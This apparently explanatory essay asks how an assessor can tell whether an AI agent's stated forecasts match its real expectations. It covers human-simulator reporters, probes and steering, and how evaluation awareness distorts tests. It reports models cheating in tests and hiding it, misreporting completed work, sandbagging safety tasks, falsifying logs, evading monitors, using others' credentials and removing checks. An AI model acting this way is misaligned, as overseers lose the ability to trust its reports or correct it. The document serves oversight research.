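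In another version, the two exchange recommended actions instead of numbers, and the limit falls to $1/(\epsilon\delta)$, or 100 rounds. This sounds like the agreement about what to do that the engineer wants, but the proof assumes the shared aim. Both parties work out their recommendations with the human's utility function, so the model recommends whatever would be best for the doctor according to its own forecast.

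That assumption fails for the disk-space agent. The agent and the engineer already have identical forecasts, so neither can learn anything from the other's next message. She recommends checking the backups and it recommends deleting everything, and they can keep repeating these recommendations without ever agreeing.

If the engineer and the agent have pooled their evidence and reached the same forecasts but still choose differently, different beliefs about those outcomes cannot explain the disagreement. Either one of them is planning badly or they want different things. This inference holds only if the forecasts the agent gives her are the ones it acts on, not the ones it thinks she expects to hear.

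## Reading an agent's expectations from its words and its internal activity

An engineer who wants to compare her forecasts with her agent's can ask the agent for its forecasts, read the reasoning it writes as it works, infer them from its actions, or look for them in the model's internal activity. The agent's forecast is most useful to her when it differs from her own, so the worst fault a method can have is to return her own beliefs instead of the agent's.

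### Two reporters with the same training score

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how training could produce that fault. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the video still shows a diamond. The model could only predict that video by taking the swap or the tampering into account, so it has information that the people watching lack.

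The obvious remedy is to add a second part to the model, called a reporter, that uses the model's internal calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. Developers would train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stayed honest on harder ones.

Two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A "direct translator" reports the model's own conclusion about the diamond in human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and reports that. As long as people label every training scene correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. If people mislabel 10 scenes out of 1,000, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches 990, so training favours the simulator.

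Suppose the disk-space agent has the same reporter. The engineer judges each job by a dashboard that lists the backups' names and sizes. The agent plans to move the backups with a tool that will probably corrupt them but leave files with the right names and sizes. As in the earlier forecasts, the engineer estimates a 10% chance of losing the backups, while the model's internal estimate is 60%. A direct translator would report the model's figures, so the assessor would see the gap and investigate. A human simulator would report the engineer's figures, so the assessor would record perfect projection congruence, at least on forecasts, for a job that will probably destroy the backups.

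Recording the engineer's forecast before she sees the agent's guards against her drifting towards the agent, but it does nothing here because the agent can predict her forecast without seeing it. Training agents to get higher congruence scores would make the problem worse, since a human simulator also works by matching what people believe.

Forecasts have an advantage over questions about the diamond because they can later be compared with what happened. An assessor can run the job on a replica, try to restore the backups afterwards, and train the reporter on the result instead of on what the engineer thought. A human simulator would then lose points whenever the engineer was wrong. This works only for outcomes that somebody checks. If nobody tries to restore the backups, the label comes from the dashboard and the simulator scores well again. Christiano and colleagues similarly think adding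 cameras to the vault is worth doing, but they don't want to depend on it, because a capable system might find plans that fool all of the cameras.

It is unclear how often training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even in the worst case, so they treat a method as inadequate if they can describe one plausible model on which it would fail. Every method they examine in detail fails that test. They also find it plausible at first sight that a reporter would learn to translate directly, since the model has already interpreted the scene. An assessor with an ordinary agent may well have a direct translator, but she can't tell from the reporter's answers to questions she can already answer herself.

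### Asking the agent

Models can describe some of their own tendencies. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Betley and colleagues in which models described habits such as making risky decisions or writing insecure code, without being explicitly trained to describe them. Specific predictions are harder, as the weak correlations in Blandfort and Pawar's tests showed.

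Reports about the past should be easier, since the agent has already acted and there is a log to check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested this in 2026. Its cybersecurity tests ask a model to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated network, under rules about which systems it may attack. A second model read the transcripts and flagged attempts to break the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the rates for the five models ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

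In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, testers asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes a model admitted the action but presented it as allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules.

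If the disk-space agent says that nothing bad will happen to the backups, it may be hiding something, it may be mistaken about the tool, or it may not count the loss of an old backup as bad. The engineer can deal with the third possibility by asking about specific events, such as whether every customer record will still open tomorrow, but more precise wording won't help if the agent is hiding something.

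A false report can also be hard to notice. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in environments that gave it opportunities to cheat. In the few runs that the automatic grader marked as cheating, the model described its solution so innocently that the grader appeared to be wrong. But the numbers it reported differed slightly from those in its code, and the difference changed what the solution did. peralice could settle the matter by reading the code, but there is no equivalent record for checking an agent's report of what it expects.

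### Reading its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning looks like better evidence of what the model expects than an answer given afterwards, because the model produces it while it is still choosing. If the disk-space agent writes "the backups are on another disk, so this command won't touch them", the engineer learns what it expects without having to ask.

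Evaluators often have no relevant reasoning to read. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the cheating action in 87% of its cheating cases, because it adjusts how much it writes at each step. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. AISI left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it did not have full access to their reasoning. A company that rents its agent from a developer may also lack full access.

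An agent's written reasoning can omit its expectations or misstate them. An assessor can measure omissions by counting how many of the agent's important commands come with a written expectation. If only a third do, her congruence score covers only that third. Misstatements are harder to measure. AISI saw models consider whether an action would be cheating and then do it anyway, so even relevant reasoning is an unreliable guide to what a model will do next. Similarly, the explanations models give for their answers help least in predicting mistakes and unusual behaviour.

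Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) lists the faithfulness of reasoning as an open question and states that the company had no good method for deciding when to trust a monitor that reads the reasoning. An assessor can partly check faithfulness by editing the reasoning. The assessor could copy the agent just before it runs a command, change the sentence about the backups to its opposite, and let the copies continue. If they still run the command, that sentence probably wasn't guiding the agent. If they stop, the sentence affects what the agent does, though other influences that the agent never wrote down may affect it too.

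### Comparing what the agent does when told and untold

An agent's actions can give away a belief that it never states. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *From Imitation to Introspection*, define situational awareness by a property they call decision accordance. Someone runs the agent normally and records its decision. She then runs it again after telling it explicitly what its situation is, for example that it is being tested. The agent is aware of its situation if

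$$D_{\text{untold}} = D_{\text{told}}.$$

The thought behind this is that telling an agent something it already knows shouldn't change what it does.

Telling an agent information that doesn't matter to its choices also leaves its behavior unchanged. An agent that behaves identically in tests and in real use would therefore satisfy the equation even if it couldn't tell which it was in. Chen and colleagues scored ten models on multiple-choice questions, taking those on situational awareness from the Situational Awareness Dataset, and did not try the comparison in their experiments.

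peralice did make a comparison of this kind, in one environment where the models often cheat. Adding a sentence to the prompt to say that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same sentence changed the older Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. By the equation, Fable 5.1 is the more aware of the two, because being told made almost no difference to it. The more natural reading is that Fable 5.1 didn't act on the information, whether or not it already had it, while Fable 5.2 did act on it and had not been fully relying on it before. peralice calls the result very tentative, and picked this environment because an earlier experiment had shown the most telling change there.

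A third condition would mend the test. Suppose that copies of the disk-space agent delete the only backup in 5% of runs when told that the server is a replica, in 40% when told that it is live, and in 12% when told nothing. The untold copies have gone

$$\frac{40 - 12}{40 - 5} = 80\%$$

of the way from "live" behaviour to "replica" behaviour. If the agent believes what it is told, this suggests that it usually recognises the replica unaided. If the two told groups had behaved alike, the denominator would be zero, and the assessor would know that the test can't measure this agent's awareness.

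The same design could recover expectations about the task, which projection congruence requires. Chen and colleagues define belief similarly. An agent responds to a statement if its decision depends on whether the statement is true, and it believes the statement if it decides as it would after observing that the statement was true. The assessor could therefore tell some copies of the agent that a second backup exists, tell others that none does, and tell the rest nothing about it. If the untold copies delete the folder as readily as those told that a second backup exists, they are acting on the belief that there is one, whatever they say when asked.

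This partly separates beliefs from aims, because every copy has the same aims and only the information differs. But the agent that is indifferent to losing the backups would delete them in all three groups, so its behaviour wouldn't show whether it thinks a second copy exists. It would show the indifference, unless the agent disregarded the message. Any such message also draws attention to the backups, as a freeze-probe question does, so even the copies that were told good news may become more careful.

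### How a linear probe works

Each layer of a language model represents each token of text (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond roughly to directions in this space, which researchers can find with linear probes. Nguyen and colleagues used a linear probe to find a direction for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

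1. Write pairs of texts that differ only in the concept. Their simplest pairs asked the model whether it was aware of undergoing an evaluation. One text in each pair answered yes and the other no.
2. Run the model on both texts and record the activations of the answer token at one layer.
3. Average the activations for each kind of text and subtract, which gives the direction $v = \bar{h}_{\text{test}} - \bar{h}_{\text{real}}$. Scale it to a standard length.
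4. For a new text with $T$ tokens, measure how far the activations point in that direction, and average over the tokens:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t \cdot v.$$

5. Choose a threshold, and classify texts that score above it as tests.

Such a probe is usually scored by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Nguyen and colleagues trained probes on six sets of text at each of the model's 80 layers. The best scored 0.829 on questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which was also the source of its training text. The probe trained on the simple yes-or-no pairs scored 0.816 on the same questions and generalized better to other text. Random directions scored 0.517, and classifiers based only on the prompt's length or its special characters scored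 0.584 and 0.598. The researchers chose the best layer using the same questions they report scores for, which will have raised the probes' scores slightly.

They then applied the yes-or-no probe to prompts from existing tests of deception. It classified 100% of the prompts from an insider-trading test as tests, 94% from a sandbagging test and 81% from a role-playing test, but only 37% from a set of short, realistic situations. The probe may be responding partly to format, because the prompts it classified as tests tended to have more structure, and it also flagged real users' maths questions that looked like benchmark items. Nayan and colleagues' control, which varied format and purpose independently, would be as useful for probes as it was for models' own answers.

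An AUROC of 0.8 shows that the model's activity carries information about whether a text is a test. It would be a poor basis for judging any single run, since the probe scores a random non-test text above a random test text about one time in five.

### From detecting a concept to changing it

A probe can find information that the model never uses. An analyst could probably work out from a person's accent where she grew up, but that doesn't mean her upbringing influenced what she ordered for lunch. Steering tests for influence by changing the activations while the model runs:

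$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one weakens it. If adding the concept's direction changes the model's behaviour, and adding a random direction of the same size doesn't, the concept's direction probably plays some part in the behaviour.

Nguyen and colleagues tried this on a model that they had instructed to hide what it knew. On 1,000 questions about hazardous subjects, the instruction cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. They steered it along several directions and calculated how much of the lost accuracy came back:

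$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{steered accuracy} - 15.6}{58.6 - 15.6}.$$

Steering with the probes recovered less than 5%, or about two percentage points of accuracy. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into thousands of more specific directions, called features, which researchers label. Steering with the best of these features recovered 25%. Adding a sentence to the prompt to suggest that the model was in real use recovered 83%.

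The probe that detected evaluation awareness fairly well was therefore almost useless for changing this behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model wasn't using what the probe detected to decide when to hide its knowledge, which makes sense since it was following an instruction. The sparse features are hard to interpret too. One labelled "Japanese emoticons and cutesy text expressions" recovered about 22%, nearly as much as the best feature. Perhaps some of these interventions just disrupted the model's attempt to answer wrongly.

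### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude

Anthropic ran a more thorough steering experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 14 directions that seemed related to evaluation awareness. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features, with labels such as "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real scenario. The experimenters weakened one direction at a time, at every token, and counted how often the model did something misaligned, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct.

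| Test | Awareness verbalised without steering | Misaligned actions without steering | Highest rate with awareness suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented opportunities to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the first test, suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention being tested less often. Suppressing some of them also raised the rate of misaligned actions, mostly to 1–5% and in one case to 8–9%. Steering with ten random features at the same strength reduced these mentions by less and produced no misaligned actions, which is good evidence that the increase isn't just from disturbing the model. The 8–9% figure is the largest of 14 results, each from only 100 prompts, so it probably overstates that direction's effect. It was still below the roughly 11% that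 the older Claude Sonnet 4 reached without steering.

In one case, the unsteered model refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. With one of the directions suppressed, it deleted them. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that the model's unspoken awareness of being tested contributed to the refusal. If so, an assessor who relied on the model's words would have missed that awareness. But the steered model deleted the files without discussing the ethics, so the steering may have impaired its reasoning instead.

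Some directions may also have mixed evaluation awareness with ethics, so that suppressing those directions suppressed both, though Anthropic considers this less likely. Anthropic also looked at 1,000 unsteered responses from an earlier version of the model. Among those that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted which responses were misaligned only slightly better than chance. The directions seem to influence behaviour, but they explain little of its ordinary variation.

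The effect can also occur in a model that isn't scheming. Anthropic points out that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. In longer simulated conversations, suppression mostly made the model more likely to follow harmful instructions, and did not lead it to pursue aims of its own.

The same card describes a way of reading what a model came close to writing. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Anthropic exaggerated the difference between the new model's logits and those of its predecessor:

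$$\ell = \ell_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{new}} - \ell_{\text{old}}).$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives Sonnet 4.5, and setting $\alpha = 1$ gives a model that exaggerates how Sonnet 4.5 differs from Sonnet 4. The exaggerated model mentioned being tested more often and earlier than Sonnet 4.5 did, including in a scenario that Sonnet 4.5 treated as real. This suggests that the probabilities Sonnet 4.5 assigned to words contained some information about testing before it was strong enough to appear in the words it wrote. Amplification also made the model blunter with users who got facts wrong, so not everything it produces reflects a hidden belief.

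Results for later models vary. Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, the steered model cooperated more with misuse and harmful instructions, but suppression had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. For Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, suppression increased deception more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic reported in its June card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that evaluation awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly.

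For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review the transcripts of its automated audit, and a judge score each one. cheema reports that in 43% of the transcripts, internal readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about which way those choices went or how large the effect was. Without that information, an assessor can't tell whether the model would have behaved worse if it had been unaware of the test.

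### From a concept to a forecast

All these experiments look for one concept, roughly "this is a test". To measure projection congruence, the assessor would need the agent's priorities and its probabilities for a range of outcomes.

Chen and colleagues trained probes for belief, intention and sequential planning. Each probe learned only to distinguish the internal activity that accompanies right answers from the activity that accompanies wrong ones, so it might show that a plan for stacking blocks is correct without showing which block goes where. Steering along similar directions rarely improved the models' answers, and strong steering often made them much worse.

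An assessor could try to build a probe for the agent's forecast of whether a server's disk will fill up. She would freeze the agent on many replica servers, record its activations, and run each server forward several times to see how often the disk filled up. Then she would train the probe to predict that frequency from the activations. Because the labels would come from what happened on the servers, the probe would not be trained to repeat the engineer's opinion.

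Even an accurate probe might not be reading the agent's forecast. The activations probably encode the disk's size and how fast the logs are growing, and the probe could have combined the two into a prediction that the agent never made. Steering would help to tell these cases apart. If pushing the activations towards "the disk will fill up" made the agent clear more space, the agent would appear to be using something like that forecast. If the push changed nothing, the assessor would have a probe that predicts whether the disk will fill up, but no evidence that the agent uses that prediction. Even a successful probe would cover only one outcome, and she would need others for the backups, the downtime and anything else that mattered, including outcomes she hadn't thought of.

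Tools that turn activations into words could in principle describe outcomes that nobody had listed. Anthropic used one on Mythos Preview. When a user tried to manipulate the model into helping with a darknet marketplace, the model refused on ethical grounds, while the tool's output described the situation as an adversarial safety evaluation. Such output could also express a plan or a probability. But the tool is a reporter in Christiano and colleagues' sense, and it raises the same doubt, since its description might translate the model's activity or might only be a plausible account that anyone could have written after reading the conversation. An assessor could check by giving another model the conversation alone and asking it to describe the situation. If the two descriptions usually matched, she would have no evidence that the tool's output reflected anything beyond the transcript.

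## What happens when the agent knows it is being assessed

Assessors choose when to measure an agent's expectations and usually build the setting, whatever method they use, from a direct question to a linear probe. An agent that recognises the assessment may act or answer differently. How much this distorts the results depends on how often agents recognise assessments and whether they then behave better or worse.

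### How well models recognise a test

In 2025, Needham and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of whether models can tell tests from real use. They had nine models sort 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources into the two categories. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an AUROC of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On agents' transcripts it scored 0.95, against 0.996 for people. Plain chat was harder, with the best models scoring between 0.71 and 0.77, against 0.81 for people. Agents' transcripts tend to be longer, which probably gives a reader more clues.

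Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, revised the method and applied it to 12 models and 13 benchmarks. They collected 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. A model reads a transcript and then answers up to five questions, which the researchers pick from a list of 20 because they bring out that particular model's ability best. Its score for the transcript is

$$P(\text{eval}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k,$$

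where $K$ is the number of questions and $v_k$ is 1 if the answer to question $k$ points to a test and 0 if it points to real use. Some questions ask outright whether the conversation was an evaluation. Others come at it sideways, for example by asking whether a subtly wrong answer would have hurt anyone in the real world.

AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested scored higher than the company's older ones. All three have since released stronger models.

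The wording of the question made a surprising difference. When GPT-5.4 read transcripts from two benchmarks of practical work, it almost never called them tests when asked about the motive behind the conversation, but did so over 89% of the time when asked about the conversation's origin. A model can apparently conclude that a task came from a benchmark and still treat it as practical work. The source of the real conversations also mattered, because every model found those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most natural. A collection with many of them would therefore make any model look better at telling tests from real use.

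Asking a model whether a transcript comes from an evaluation may also make it more likely to answer yes. AUROC partly corrects for this, because a question that made every transcript seem slightly more test-like would leave their order unchanged. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound, reasoning that a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. They assume that the model answers honestly, but did not check this. The bound also seems less reliable for agents, which can look for evidence while they work. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, describes models that searched for files with names like "grader.py" during tests.

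Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test avoids asking it a leading question. But this gives only a lower bound on how often the model suspects a test, because it can do so without writing it down. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues cite a study by Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception. In it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluation in up to a third of its scheming runs. Models that don't write out reasoning mentioned it less than 1% of the time, but their behaviour did not clearly suggest they were unaware. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* likewise found almost no stated awareness in most open-weight models, and warns that monitoring only outputs will miss awareness that a model acts on without stating.

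### When awareness improves behaviour

A common worry is that an agent behaves well because it knows somebody is checking. peralice's experiment fits this worry. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when it was told, in one sentence, that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

That environment was a honeypot, a test that deliberately leaves an easy way to cheat. Across a benchmark of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, mostly in two environments, against about 30% for the next most honest model. peralice then tried an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws in its scoring, and raised the target so that it was hard to reach honestly. Fable 5.2 cheated by doing an unusual amount of work outside the function that the test measured and by tailoring its solution to the test cases. Its good record on honeypots may therefore be a poor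 guide to what it does on tasks that aren't honeypots.

This work took a couple of days and used one ordinary task as the control. The added sentence was also far more explicit than anything a model would normally read. The post's title originally called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice changed it after Tim Hua questioned that description in a comment.

An older study by OpenAI and Apollo Research gives more direct evidence of cause and effect. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as lying or deliberately underperforming. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The training also made the models state more explicitly that they suspected a test. Removing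 those suspicions from the written reasoning increased covert actions, and adding suspicions reduced them. Some of the improvement therefore came from models recognising tests, and nobody knows how much would persist in real use.

### When awareness makes it worse

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. Their test gives an agent a long task with a barrier in the way, such as a warning or a restriction, and the agent succeeds if it respects the barrier. They compared six models' results with similar decisions in anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae.

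The models wrote that they were being evaluated in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model. They wrongly wrote the same in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases, so such a remark is weak evidence that a model is in a test. Success depended heavily on what a model thought the test measured. A model succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly inferred that the test measured respect for warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test measured resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions that an attacker has planted in material the agent reads).

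That could happen on the disk-space job. Suppose the backup folder contains a note that reads "Only copy, do not delete". An agent that thinks it is in a test of caution leaves the folder alone. One that thinks it is in a test of prompt injection may decide that the note is the attack, ignore it and delete the folder. In ordinary use, the agent might simply have believed the note.

The two success rates don't prove that the guess caused the behaviour, because a conspicuous warning may be easier to obey and also give away what the test is about. Hsu and Arnesen therefore varied what they told the agent. Telling it that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its success substantially, in opposite directions. This is good evidence that a model's interpretation of a test can change the result, but weaker evidence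 that misinterpretation explains the whole gap, since telling an agent that the test measures respect for warnings is close to telling it to respect them. The test cases also matched the real cases only approximately, so the test may just have been harder.

These results may not conflict with peralice's. The sentence that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour identified the task as a test and also described what the benchmark measures. "Agent behaviour" is a broad hint, but a model that had been wondering whether to cheat could probably use it to decide.

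Other experiments also suggest that the supposed purpose of a test affects a model's behavior more than the fact that it is a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorted the remarks of the open model Qwen3-32B into those that treated a request as a test of ability and those that treated it as a test of limits. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when it thought the user was testing its ability. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks framed as either safety research or capabilities research. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that the model completed about 10% of the hidden scoring items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Thezvi also quotes OpenAI's Marcus Williams, who offers a simpler explanation than strategic underperformance, that the model found the tasks dubious and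 didn't want to refuse outright.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues point out that an agent may also behave badly because it believes nothing in a simulation has consequences. If the disk-space agent has worked out that the server is a replica, it may reason that the backups aren't real and that deleting them is the quickest way to finish. The engineer would then record recklessness that she might never see in production.

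Because the bias runs in both directions, she can't correct for awareness by marking down every good result by a fixed amount. She would first have to find out what her agent thought the test was about.

### Reasoning about the grader

It can be hard to determine what a model believes about its situation. Some models seem to use "evaluation" and "training" interchangeably within one line of reasoning. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) therefore studies a broader category, "metagaming", which covers reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the task's scenario, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test and whether or not it is right. For example, an agent is metagaming if it leaves the backups alone because "there may be a hidden check", but not if it does so because the company needs them.

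Researchers followed OpenAI's o3 through a stage of training meant only to make it more capable, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of runs in which o3 mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage included no such tests. Metagaming, the broader category that includes such mentions, also rose on capability tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since in at least one test metagaming became steadily more common while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same.

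In one test, the model fills in a survey about which new powers it would want, then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers. During training, it reasoned more and more about who might be checking, but the rate at which it falsified the copy went up and down with no significant net change.

Safety training had mixed effects on metagaming. In a test where the agent can falsify safety logs, the share of runs with metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% by the time OpenAI released o3, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another test, where the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% of runs, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the drop in the first test means the model learned to act well for good reasons or learned to stop writing its suspicions down. Training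 a model not to metagame could have the same ambiguous result.

Metagaming in writing was rare in ordinary use. OpenAI's reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations, far below the 4.6% to 23.5% that Hsu and Arnesen found for stated suspicion of a test. The two studies covered different models and counted different things. Hsu and Arnesen also looked at decisions that resemble a safety test, which are the ones an alignment assessor cares about and presumably the ones most likely to make a model suspicious.

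### What developers conclude

Developers now accept that evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from their own tests. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, concedes that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. The models may also know more than researchers think about how they are monitored, which would make it harder to be confident that they can't exploit gaps in the monitoring. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that Apollo Research, an outside assessor, cited evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

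The problem seems to be growing. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. At Anthropic, the share of audit transcripts in which evaluation awareness influenced a choice rose from 32% for Claude Opus 5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2.

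One response is to aim for models that behave the same whether or not they think they are being tested, instead of trying to keep them from knowing. cheema uses the term "evaluation invariance" for this consistency. Anthropic asks for it in the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Claude may point out a suspected test, but is asked to act as though the consequences may be real. Invariance seems the better goal because it could still hold as models get better at spotting tests. The 43% figure suggests that Mythos 5.2 doesn't have it yet, since knowing about a test would not affect an invariant model's choices.

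OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, acknowledges that awareness can make a test overestimate or underestimate how often a model will misbehave. It adds that in Hsu and Arnesen's study, models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still informative for comparing models. This supports relying on the test when models' scores differ widely, but it is less reliable when they are close. If one model scored 50% in the test and 10 points higher in use, and another scored 40% and 37 points higher, the second would be much safer in use, at 77% against 60%, despite its lower test score.

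### Realistic tests, monitoring and audits

The obvious remedy is to make tests look like real work. Williams and colleagues, who forecast misbehaviour by replaying real conversations with a new model, found that the model suspected a test about as often during the replay as in actual use. Replaying agent sessions is harder, because the agent may run a command that wasn't run in the original session. OpenAI has another language model invent the response, using a snapshot of the files and a record of earlier responses. The agent may notice if the invented response contradicts something it has already seen. OpenAI also warns that a setting that convinces one generation of models can fail to convince the next, so the tests have to be rebuilt repeatedly.

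*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that evaluation awareness depended on how plausible the task was rather than on how realistic the scenario was. Even if the engineer gave every file on the replica a believable date, a request that no engineer would make could still arouse the agent's suspicion.

Some evidence supports tests based on real failures. After incidents with a long-running model, OpenAI paused its internal use, turned the failures into tests, and found that better performance on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. But such tests cover only the kinds of failure that have already happened.

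A test can mislead even if the model doesn't detect it. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* describes a test in which a model designs a company's security systems and believes the job is real. If the model is later given a different job, its behaviour in the test may not carry over. The engineer would have this problem if she tested her agent alone on the replica and then had it share the real server with three other agents.

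Realistic tests also do little to expose a cautious schemer. In *Plan B for Alignment*, Brazilek and Ornament (2026) discuss an agent that behaves as if it is being tested unless it is sure that it isn't. If it needs to be 99% sure that it is in real use, a replica that leaves it 95% sure will reveal nothing. They suggest making real use look more like a test, so that such an agent never becomes sure enough to act. Hsu and Arnesen's results are a reason for caution, because an honest agent that thinks it is being tested may misread the test's purpose and ignore a genuine warning.

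Monitoring real use avoids the need to build a convincing simulation. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitors and of misrepresenting success, each in around 2% of sessions. One agent said it had converted a set of software tests after deleting one that it couldn't convert. But an agent that reasons about oversight can still behave well only where it expects monitoring. Monitoring also detects some harms, such as a deleted backup, only after they have happened, and it may take years to reveal a failure that happens once in a million jobs. It may also be getting harder. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

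Audits can look for the rare failures. OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for ways to make a model misbehave, changing the task after each attempt. The agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up replacement records without telling the user. These findings are useful even if the model suspected a test, because they show what it is able and willing to do under some conditions. An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Anthropic's 43% figure comes from audit transcripts, and an auditor that keeps adding temptations may also be making the task less like ordinary work.

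To combine these methods, the engineer could choose a common, harmless decision, such as whether the agent obeys a note asking it not to touch a folder of old logs, and compare how often it obeys on the replica and on the real server. A large gap in either direction would be a reason to distrust the replica's results on the backups. A small gap would be only mildly reassuring, because an agent might treat a folder of old logs quite differently from the only copy of the customer records.

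### When the assessor compares forecasts

None of these experiments involved forecasts, so we can only infer how awareness affects forecast agreement. An agent that knows the engineer will compare its forecast with hers can give the forecast it thinks she expects. In the made-up figures below, the agent has the same beliefs about the disk-space job in both of its columns.

| Outcome | Engineer | Agent, unaware of the comparison | Agent, aware of the comparison |
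|---|---|---|---|
| Space freed, backups kept | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Space freed, backups deleted | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Job failed | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The total variation distance between the engineer's forecast and the agent's falls from 0.50 to 0.05.

The agent wouldn't have to be scheming to do this. It might think the engineer wants a forecast that fits the team's plan, or it might have learned in training that graders reward answers they already agree with. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of o3 from different stages of training and taught them that their grader wanted one thing and their users or developers another. The later versions sided more with the grader. An agent could also exaggerate its disagreement if it took the comparison for a test of independent judgement, much as some of OpenAI's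 models ignored warnings because they thought they were supposed to resist them.

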